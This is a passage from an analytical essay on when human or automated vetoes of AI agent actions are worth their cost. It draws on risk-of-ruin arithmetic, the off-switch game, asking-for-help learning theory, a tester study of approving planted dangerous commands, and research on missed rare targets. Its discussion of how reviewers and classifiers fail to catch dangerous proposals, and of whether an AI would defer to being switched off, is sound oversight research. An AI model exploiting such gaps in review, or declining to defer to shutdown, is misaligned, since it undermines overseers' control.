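This argument depends on learning something during the delay. If the company waits three months and learns nothing about the customer's needs, its best choice is still to delete the data, and it has lost $500 by waiting. Bernanke makes the same point about investment, where uncertainty has no effect on the decision if nobody expects to reduce it soon.

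Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it yields is not very good. Suppose someone asks around during the three months, and this inquiry detects a real need for the data with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth $500 + $2,650 × *s*, compared with $1,000 for deleting now, so it is the better choice if *s* is above about 19%. An inquiry that misses a real need four times out of five is still just good enough. If asking takes an hour instead of three months, the delay costs almost nothing and an even weaker inquiry is enough.

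Some harms come to light only when people use a system. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2025) argues that if regulators learn about AI's harms from its real-world use, this generally favors faster adoption, because delay also postpones the learning. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, explains that this argument is weaker if nobody can reverse the adoption, because regulators may then learn of a harm too late to act. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume instead that society can learn about the risks over time, and they find that gradual adoption is best. Their paper differs from Gans's mainly in what people can learn about AI without committing to adopt it.

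These papers are about whole technologies. A reviewer of single proposals often has an easier option, which is to ask for a trial run. The agent can run a migration on a copy of the database, or send a message to ten customers before sending it to 10,000. A trial provides information that comes only from acting, while keeping most of the action reversible. A veto with a request for a trial is therefore likely to be worth more than a refusal alone, after which nobody may learn anything.

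The OECD chapter found only a few estimates of quasi-option value, and they point in different directions. A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but this mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. For Clear Lake in Iowa, a survey of 158 people estimated how much less they would pay for cleaner water if they had to commit now instead of learning more first. The reduction was more than 75% of the average amount they were willing to pay. The Costa Rican estimate comes from a model and the Iowan one from answers to hypothetical questions, so neither is much help in estimating what a company would gain by delaying an agent's action. The company would have to work out the value for each kind of proposal, using the cost of delay, the chance of regret and the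 cost of reversal.

### Small risks of ruin, repeated

The examples so far have involved one decision, but an agent may take 100,000 actions in a year. Some irreversible losses end the whole enterprise, so no later success can make up for them. If each action independently has a probability *q* of causing such a loss, the chance of surviving *N* actions is (1 − *q*)^*N*, or roughly exp(−*qN*). With a risk of one in 100,000 per action, the chance of surviving 100,000 actions is about 37%.

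A reviewer with catch rate *d* reduces the risk per action from *q* to (1 − *d*)*q*. The chance of ruin over 100,000 actions becomes

1 − exp(−(1 − *d*))

| Catch rate for ruinous proposals | Ruin within 100,000 actions | Ruin within 1 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 50% | 39% | 99% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

On average, one proposal in every 100,000 is ruinous. A reviewer who catches 90% of these lowers the year's chance of ruin from 63% to 9.5%. That reviewer vetoes, on average, less than one ruinous proposal a year, so the year's record would usually contain one such veto or none.

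A 90% catch rate makes the agent's expected run before ruin ten times as long, but the last column shows that the chance of ruin over ten years is back to 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a 99.9% catch rate. If the reviewer refused only 13.6% of ruinous proposals, the share of Anthropic's paid testers who refused the command it planted, the chance of ruin in the first year would still be 58%. Any constant risk leads to ruin almost surely over a long enough run, so a reviewer can only delay ruin unless somebody uses the delay to make the agent safer.

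These figures assume that the risk per action is known and that the actions are independent. If the owner thinks the agent is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a risk of two in 100,000 per action, the average risk is the same as before, but the chance of ruin in the first year is 43% instead of 63%. Each year without a disaster would also make it more likely that the agent is safe. The table is therefore a guide to how risks accumulate and should not be used to forecast when a particular agent will fail.

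The risk of ruin makes review more valuable even if every disaster is the same size. Suppose a company plans a million actions, where each ordinary action earns $20, each review costs $1 and each disaster costs $1 million. If the company can absorb the disasters, it should expect ten of them without review. A reviewer who catches 90% of them prevents nine, which is worth $8 million after the cost of review. If instead the first disaster closes the company, the same reviewer is worth about $10.4 million. The extra value comes entirely from irreversibility, because the company would probably suffer only one disaster but would lose everything it could have earned afterwards.

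### Learning when to ask

A company might hope to review every proposal at first and fewer as the agent learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied whether an agent can do this safely. In their model, the agent faces a series of situations, and in each it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

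Most research on learning of this kind adds up payoffs instead of multiplying them. An agent then counts as successful if its average shortfall, or *regret*, approaches zero. By that standard, 1,000 mistakes in a million actions might be an excellent result, but a low average doesn't make the agent safe if any of those mistakes could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving the whole period minus the agent's. They want this total to approach zero as the period gets longer, while the agent asks the mentor about a smaller and smaller share of situations. The agent never observes how risky its actions were and learns only from the mentor's answers.

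The agent can learn about situations it has not asked about only if they are connected to ones it has. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Under this assumption, copying the answer reduces the chance of survival by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

Their first theorem shows that this is not enough in general. If an agent's rate of asking falls towards zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1 as the period gets longer, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would almost certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right answer, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. In sections where it has never asked, the agent can only guess. Each wrong guess is only slightly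 dangerous, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

Suppose, for example, that *L* is 1 and an agent makes a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 sections but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. Each wrong decision carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about one in 77,000. The arithmetic is the same as in the ruin table, but here the risk comes from the agent's ignorance.

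The agent can do better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' main positive theorem assumes that the agent knows a class of possible rules that includes the mentor's, and that this class has limited complexity by one of two standard measures. Under the less strict measure, the situations must also be somewhat random, so that an adversary cannot choose each one exactly. The agent can then bring both its total regret and its rate of asking towards zero as the period gets longer.

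The agent in the proof does this in two ways. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and gives less weight to candidate rules that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks before taking an action if its situation is far from every recorded situation in which the mentor took that action, which limits how dangerous each remaining mistake can be.

In a sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that also have to achieve something. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading permanently to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell". An agent that can learn only by trying cannot know which to choose. Under some earlier definitions of regret, an agent that went to Hell would count as successful if it then did as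 well as anyone can there. They instead compare the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned on the mentor's own path. Under conditions similar to those of the earlier theorem, the average shortfall and the rate at which the agent asks for help both approach zero.

The proof links safety to reward. If the agent is very unlikely to do anything irreversible that the mentor would have avoided, it will probably end up in situations about as good as the mentor's. Its total regret is at most *T* + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem, where *T* is the number of steps. If the regret in the catastrophe problem shrinks as *T* grows, so does the agent's average loss of reward per step.

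The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the rate of asking over *T* steps falls in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). Ignoring constants, the limit after a million steps is 3% for one number, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. With ten numbers, halving the limit takes about four million times as many steps. A real agent might need to ask far less often, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it needs a lot of computation and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the need to ask.

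The value of the theorems also depends on the mentor, since a guarantee that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor is worth little if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such person exists. A mentor can also give the agent more information than a reviewer with a veto. When there are only two possible actions, such as deleting a file or leaving it alone, a veto of one tells the agent to take the other. When there are many, a veto rules out one and leaves the agent to guess among the rest. The agent in the theorems always asks when it should, whereas the off-switch game, another model of human control, is used to study whether an AI system would have any reason to defer to a person.

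The value of human review depends on which proposals people see. Suppose a reviewer has time for only 1% of an agent's 100,000 proposals, of which one on average is ruinous. If the reviewer sees a random sample, they can catch at most 1% of ruinous proposals on average, and the chance of ruin stays at about 63%. Suppose the agent instead sends the 1% that are least familiar to it, and these include 90% of the ruinous ones. A reviewer who vetoes 80% of the ruinous proposals they see then catches 72% of all ruinous proposals, and the chance of ruin falls to 24% for the same amount of work. Even a perfect reviewer could only lower it to 9.5%, because the other 10% of ruinous proposals look familiar to the agent and never reach a person.

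## The objection that reviewers miss the proposals that matter

A reviewer who receives a dangerous proposal still has to refuse it. The arguments from heavy tails and from irreversibility both depend on this happening often enough, especially for the worst proposals.

### The assumption in the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot whose job is to serve a person, but which lacks information about how much the person values a particular action. The person knows this value, *U*, which is negative if the action would do harm. The robot moves first and has three options:

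- It can act without asking, which is worth *U*.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A robot that cannot ask does best by acting if the average value E[*U*] is positive, and by switching itself off if it is negative. A robot that asks a rational person obtains *U* whenever *U* is positive and 0 otherwise. The gain from asking is therefore

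value of deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Like quasi-option value, this can never be negative. If the action looks good on average, the formula reduces to

value of deferring = (probability of harm) × (average size of the harm)

which is the expected loss that the person would remove. Suppose an action has a 999 in 1,000 chance of gaining $20,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million. It is worth $9,980 on average, so a robot acting alone would go ahead. Asking a rational person raises the average to $19,980, and the difference of $10,000 is the expected loss. Asking pays even though the action is 99.9% certain to be good.

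That $10,000 depends entirely on the person recognizing the one bad case in 1,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the person's choice had nothing to do with *U*, pressing the off switch would be like a random lightning strike, and the robot would do at least as well by never asking.

They also consider a person who makes mistakes. In this noisy version, the person allows the action with probability

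1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With β near zero the person is rational, and with a very large β the person might as well toss a coin. The chance of allowing a large harm of size *L* is about exp(−*L*/β), so it shrinks exponentially as the stakes grow. Suppose the person allows 97% of good actions worth $20 each. Then β is about $5.75, and the same person would allow a $100 harm about once in 35 million times. A reviewer like this could approve nearly everything and still almost never let a disaster through.

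Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that only some people should be able to switch off an AI system. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off button, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's choice would hardly depend on whether the car was driving badly.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replace the noise formula with any pattern of human error. It follows from their analysis that asking is better than acting when

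catch rate × expected loss > (share of good actions vetoed) × expected gain

If the person in the example vetoes 3% of good actions, the right-hand side is about $600, so the catch rate must exceed 6%. But this formula applies one catch rate to harms of every size. Reviewer A in the worked example had a 99% catch rate but removed only 1% of the loss. The tail argument depends on a good catch rate for the largest harms, which the noisy version of the game simply assumes.

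### What paid testers approved

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human approval with its automated check. It had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

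The testers vetoed 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, a classifier that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110. The testers' veto rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

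No value of β in the noisy off-switch game can produce these results, because even the most error-prone person in that model vetoes a harmful action at least half the time. The testers approved 86% of the harmful actions, so most testers were probably not weighing the command at all.

They had less reason to do so than a real user would. They worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing there could do harm. Anthropic was also testing its own product shortly before a launch. It doesn't report how often either side wrongly vetoed a command, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones can be much harder to recognize. Working developers could catch well over or well under 13.6% of dangerous commands, but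 they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier.

A survey of 203 developers suggests that higher stakes do not reliably make them more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems did so more than others for six of the seven types. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

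The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, but one result suggests that people review more carefully when the stakes are higher. Respondents were least likely to skip close review when an agent requested access to passwords or other sensitive files (21%), and most likely to skip it when an agent requested access to the internet and outside tools (36%).

The next table applies the measured catch rates to the agent in the worked example, whose harmful proposals would cost $10,099,000 a year, and to an agent whose every action has a one-in-100,000 risk of ruin. It assumes each catch rate is the same for harms of every size.

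| Reviewer | Catch rate | Expected loss removed per year | Chance of ruin within 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | 63% |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.5 million | 61% |
| Person, on average | 13.6% | $1.4 million | 58% |
| Classifier | 89% | $9.0 million | 10% |

The person's vetoes save about 14 times the $100,000 that a year of review costs, and even a tired person's vetoes save five times the cost. But because 86% of the harm still gets through, the agent would lose its owner about $6.8 million a year, and the owner should switch it off. The agent is worth running only if the reviewer removes about 81% of the expected loss. The classifier does, and with it the agent would earn about $0.9 million a year, before subtracting the costs of running the classifier and of any wrong vetoes.

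### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied similar failures in visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target and varied how often one was present. When they reduced the frequency from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found this *low-prevalence effect* in searches for driving hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of cancer.

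Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarizes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers of mammograms missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when the set of images contained many.

In the worked example, one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and one in 100,000 is the $10 million disaster. Few experiments have used targets that rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of trials from a game in which players look for illegal items. The players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reading a command is a different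 task from searching an image, so these percentages may not apply to reviewing agents' commands, but reviewers probably also miss a larger share of harmful commands when those commands are rarer.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analyzing human oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two causes of missed errors. A reviewer may have poor *sensitivity*, meaning harmful and harmless proposals look alike to them. Or they may have a *response bias*, meaning they see some sign of trouble but want more evidence before objecting.

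Rarity seems to affect mainly response bias. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to find larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

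To see how much a shift in bias can matter, suppose that a reviewer scores each proposal by how dangerous it seems and vetoes those above some threshold. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless proposals and 2 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 1, the reviewer catches 84% of harmful proposals and vetoes 16% of harmless ones. With a threshold of 3, the same reviewer, who is just as perceptive, catches 16% of harmful proposals and vetoes 0.1% of harmless ones.

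In the worked example, harmless proposals outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should set the threshold at about 4.5, which catches fewer than 1% of harmful proposals. A reviewer who wants to minimize losses should set it at about 0.2. That catches 96% of harmful proposals but also vetoes 42% of harmless ones, which is worthwhile because the average harm is about 5,000 times as large as the loss from a wrong veto. Reviewers should therefore use a low threshold when harm is heavy-tailed, even though long experience of harmless proposals pushes people towards a high one.

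Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every trial whether they were right, perhaps because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Users of an AI agent get similar feedback each time a command they approved turns out fine.

Inattention and haste also cause misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people during searches and attributed most misses to mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff found that people often know a rare target is present but answer too quickly, and that they can correct many of these errors if given the chance. A short delay before an irreversible action runs might therefore let reviewers correct some mistaken approvals.

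The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment resembles the *vigilance decrement*, a decline in detection over a long period of monitoring. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling detection rate can reflect either lower sensitivity or a higher threshold. Without a count of wrong vetoes, nobody can tell which happened to the testers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires self-control, as well as knowledge, power to intervene and the right intentions. In their view, a job so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind on it fails the self-control condition, even if the person is willing.

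Paying attention doesn't help reviewers if the prompt omits what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 cases users had let every action through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. A command that runs a setup script looks the same whatever the script does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats being able to detect the relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring.

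*Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows the problem in automated reviewers. It pairs dangerous tasks with safe ones that have the same request and command. When reviewers saw only the text, they blocked both kinds alike. Information about the command's observed effects reduced both the harm and the wrong vetoes. Human reviewers would probably benefit from the same information.

### Automation bias and Green's critique

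People may also trust a proposal too readily because it comes from a machine, a tendency called *automation bias*. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names this bias, but only requires the suppliers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that its causes also include the reviewer's motivation and the organization they work in, which a supplier does not control.

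Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system's output. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight that the policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they usually make the decision worse. US judges, for example, often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raises detention rates. Explanations don't solve the problem either, and can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

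This evidence doesn't refute the tail argument, because most of it is about whether overrides improve decisions on average. The record also includes some success. Green mentions that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors, and Sterz and colleagues call the research on human oversight mixed.

Green's other criticism is harder to answer. He argues that requiring human oversight creates a false sense of security, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected and then blame the human operator for the failures. The same could happen with agents. A reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate leaves 86.4% of the expected loss in place. If the owner feels safer and gives the agent access that raises the expected loss by more than 16%, the owner is worse off than with the original access and no reviewer. Wu and colleagues found no sign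 that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer review or more safeguards, and these developers approved actions without close review more often.

The reviewer may also take the blame for a task that few people could do well. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes how a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the family, while the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, was charged with negligent homicide. Htin regards the driver's distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a mostly reliable machine.

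Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. For an agent's owner, the equivalent of these requirements would be to measure a reviewer's catch rate before relying on that reviewer.

### Fewer reviews in better places

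A defender of human review could say that Anthropic's testers were given the wrong task. Hardly anyone reads a fiftieth routine prompt carefully, but people do seem to engage with larger, less frequent questions. Claude Code users, for example, reject plans far more often than single commands. Many of the rejected plans may have been merely unhelpful, though, so the higher rejection rate shows that users are paying attention but not that they would catch a dangerous plan.

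Sending a person only the riskiest 1% of proposals may also make that person more alert. If 100 of 100,000 proposals are harmful and the 1,000 sent to the person include 90 of them, harmful proposals make up 9% of what the person sees instead of 0.1%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. The person is also less tired. If these changes raise their catch rate from 5% to 17%, they will catch 15% of all harmful proposals instead of 5%, while reviewing only 1% of the proposals. At that catch rate, they would do about as well as a tired reviewer who saw everything, even if the filter missed 70 of the 100 harmful proposals.

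*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the person either trusts it or oversees it. In one simulation, the agent learned to ask near danger, and the simulated person learned to oversee at the same points. The pair completed the task without a safety violation, even though the simulated person had no information about the goal and chose at random among actions that avoided immediate danger. The method also reduced violations in a more realistic test with language models in both roles.

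Good placement can therefore make up for a weak reviewer, at least if the reviewer responds when asked. Real people might not respond, and none took part in these tests. The person in this game can't intervene unless the agent asks, so a dangerous action goes ahead if the agent fails to recognize the danger.

The evidence that training helps is weaker. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in the size of the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also increased false alarms.

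In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by planting known targets among the ordinary trials and telling people afterwards how they had done. The benefit depended on how often they planted that kind of target. Drills might therefore teach a reviewer to stop a database deletion without preparing them for a disaster nobody had thought to rehearse.

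Incentives may help more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation does too. This is some reason to think a person protecting their own work would do better than Anthropic's testers.

Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Both measures direct human attention to cases where danger is more likely than usual, which fits the research on rare targets. But the experiment tested routine prompts, so nobody yet knows how many dangerous production changes a person would catch.

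### Human review or any review

The tail argument applies to automated reviewers as well as human ones, since a reviewer's value depends on how much expected loss it removes and what resources it uses. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more than people did, with a small amount of extra computation. If those results hold in real use, the argument mainly supports automated review.

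The case for a human reviewer then depends on what a person adds to the classifier. In the experiment, the testers caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the commands that it caught. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They may have caught fewer because the commands that the classifier missed also looked innocent to people.

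Adding a person who checks every proposal would raise the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the worked example, that would remove another $57,500 of expected loss a year, at a cost of $100,000. To break even, the person would have to catch 9% of the loss that gets past the classifier. A person who reviewed only 1,000 selected proposals would cost $1,000 and would break even by catching 0.1% of that loss.

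These figures count every command equally, but a classifier could catch 89% of harmful proposals and still, like reviewer A, always miss the $10 million one. In the worked example, that classifier would save at most $99,000 a year, while a person with a 5% chance of catching the $10 million proposal would save $500,000 on average. Anthropic's results do not show how costly the 116 missed commands would have been, so they cannot rule out this weakness.

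A classifier's mistakes can also repeat across all its users. If the same dangerous proposal appears in 100 sessions and the classifier cannot recognize it, all 100 will go ahead. If people review them instead, and each independently has a 5% chance of noticing the danger, they will stop about five, and there is a 99.4% chance that at least one person will notice. If that person reports it, the developer can warn everyone else and correct the classifier. Developers can fix such gaps fairly quickly. After the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic made changes that cut the classifier's miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

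A second classifier with a different design might provide some of the same variety more cheaply. A person has a clearer advantage when they know something unavailable to any classifier, for example that the folder an agent is about to delete holds the only copy of a colleague's work. In the off-switch game, asking the person is useful because they know *U*. An owner who wants human vetoes to matter should therefore send people the proposals whose consequences they can assess better than any automated check.

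## The objection that expected value misleads under heavy tails

An owner who pays for review needs to estimate how much expected loss it will prevent. If losses are heavy-tailed, much of that estimate can come from disasters that have never happened. The case for rare vetoes then depends on a guess about those disasters, however good the reviewer is.

### Losses nobody has seen

Take a power law whose smallest loss is 1. It follows from the earlier formula for the worst cases that

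share of expected loss from losses above *x* = *x*^(1 − alpha)

If alpha is 1.1, losses above a million account for a quarter of the expected loss, though only about one harmful proposal in 4 million causes a loss that large. If alpha is 1.5, they account for a thousandth of it.

Suppose alpha is 1.1 and an owner has records of 10,000 harmful proposals. On average, only one will have caused a loss above about 4,300, but losses above that level account for 43% of the expected loss. The average of the recorded losses will therefore usually be too low. To correct it, the owner has to assume that the power law continues well beyond the recorded losses, and the owner can't confirm that from the records.

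If alpha is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite unless something caps the losses. The next table gives the expected loss when any loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap.

| Tail exponent | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24 | 208 | 1,668 | infinite |
| 1.0 | 7.9 | 14.8 | 21.7 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

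With a tail exponent of 1.5, the cap on losses hardly affects the expected loss. With an exponent of 0.7, which Maillart and Sornette estimated for large data breaches, raising the cap a thousandfold makes the expected loss about eight times as large, so the result depends largely on the chosen cap. This is a serious problem if nobody knows how much an agent could destroy and an analyst has to pick a figure, but not if the cap is real, like a spending limit on the agent's account.

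### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have debated this problem most thoroughly for climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much a society should give up now to be better off after a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody knows.

He assumes that extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. If *C* is future consumption as a fraction of today's, an extra unit is worth *C*^(−η) times as much as it is today, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it.

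In Weitzman's main example, the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's width, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption would be finite. But they have to estimate the width (the "scale parameter") from limited observations. Each possible width gives a different bell curve, and a sensible forecast averages these curves, with more weight on those that fit the observations better. The widest curves get little weight but account for nearly all the probability of extreme outcomes. The averaged curve is a *Student-t distribution*, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails.

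Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve whose average is known but whose standard deviation must be estimated from only ten observations. If the estimate is treated as exact, an outcome five standard deviations below average has one chance in 3.5 million. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimate raises this to about one in 3,700. With 100 observations, allowing for the uncertainty makes the same outcome only about four times as likely, but it still makes an outcome ten standard deviations below average several million times as likely. Correcting the forecast for the worst outcomes therefore takes far more data than correcting it for moderately bad ones.

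These tails are heavy enough to make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. When η is 2, each drop of 1 in the logarithm of consumption makes an extra unit 7.4 times as valuable. With ten observations, going from a drop of 10 standard deviations to one of 11 reduces the probability by a factor of only about 2.6, and this factor gets closer to 1 as the drops get larger. The growth in value therefore eventually outpaces the fall in probability, whatever the number of observations.

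Weitzman's *dismal theorem* generalizes this result. He sets a minimum level of consumption and proves that the expected value of a sure extra unit in the future grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.
- People remain averse to risk at every level of consumption, however low.
- They have only finitely many observations from which to learn the scale parameter.
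- Before seeing any data, they give very large values of that parameter a probability that falls no faster than a power law.

The original distribution doesn't have to be a bell curve, and it can even have a limit on how bad outcomes get, as long as people don't know where that limit is. If their initial beliefs about the scale parameter fall off faster than a power law, the result is finite, but its size depends on those beliefs.

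To get a finite answer, Weitzman bases the minimum on what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. His parameter λ is the rate at which they trade consumption for safety. Studies of individuals suggest a value of about 100 times yearly consumption, which implies a minimum of about 1% of today's consumption when η is 2. For the end of civilization, he thinks λ should be much higher, but he doesn't know how much. If a catastrophe has probability *q* and η is 2, his equations give

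share of consumption worth paying to avoid it = *q*λ / (1 + *q*λ)

In Weitzman's own example, the risk is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, so society should pay 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. The share would be 33% if λ were 100 and 98% if λ were 10,000. The formula therefore replaces infinity with a number that depends heavily on λ, which nobody can measure.

### Criticisms of the theorem

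The climate economist William Nordhaus objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which are not met in a wide range of uncertain situations. He gave the details in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

Nordhaus objects in part to how Weitzman's utility function treats very low consumption. The function has no minimum, so utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose an asteroid might kill everybody and spending $10 trillion would deflect it. Under Weitzman's function, society should pay even if the probability of an impact is one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when preventing them is ruinously expensive. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely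 bad.

Another objection is that a heavy tail alone does not make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. If consumption itself, rather than its logarithm, has a power-law tail, that value is infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least as large as the tail exponent. Nordhaus sets the threshold one unit higher, apparently because he puts the tail exponent into a formula for the density exponent. To estimate the exponent, he examined 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For declines in output per person of more than about 15%, the exponent was 4.2. He concluded that the tail was too light for the theorem to apply, because people are rarely that averse to risk.

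Nordhaus's estimate is less reassuring for the most extreme declines, those above 70%, where it falls to 2.4, with a standard error of about 0.75. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) reports that economists usually put η between 1.5 and 4, so these cases don't rule out an infinite result. National disasters may also be a poor guide to global ones. The worst decline in the data, 89% in Liberia, happened while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

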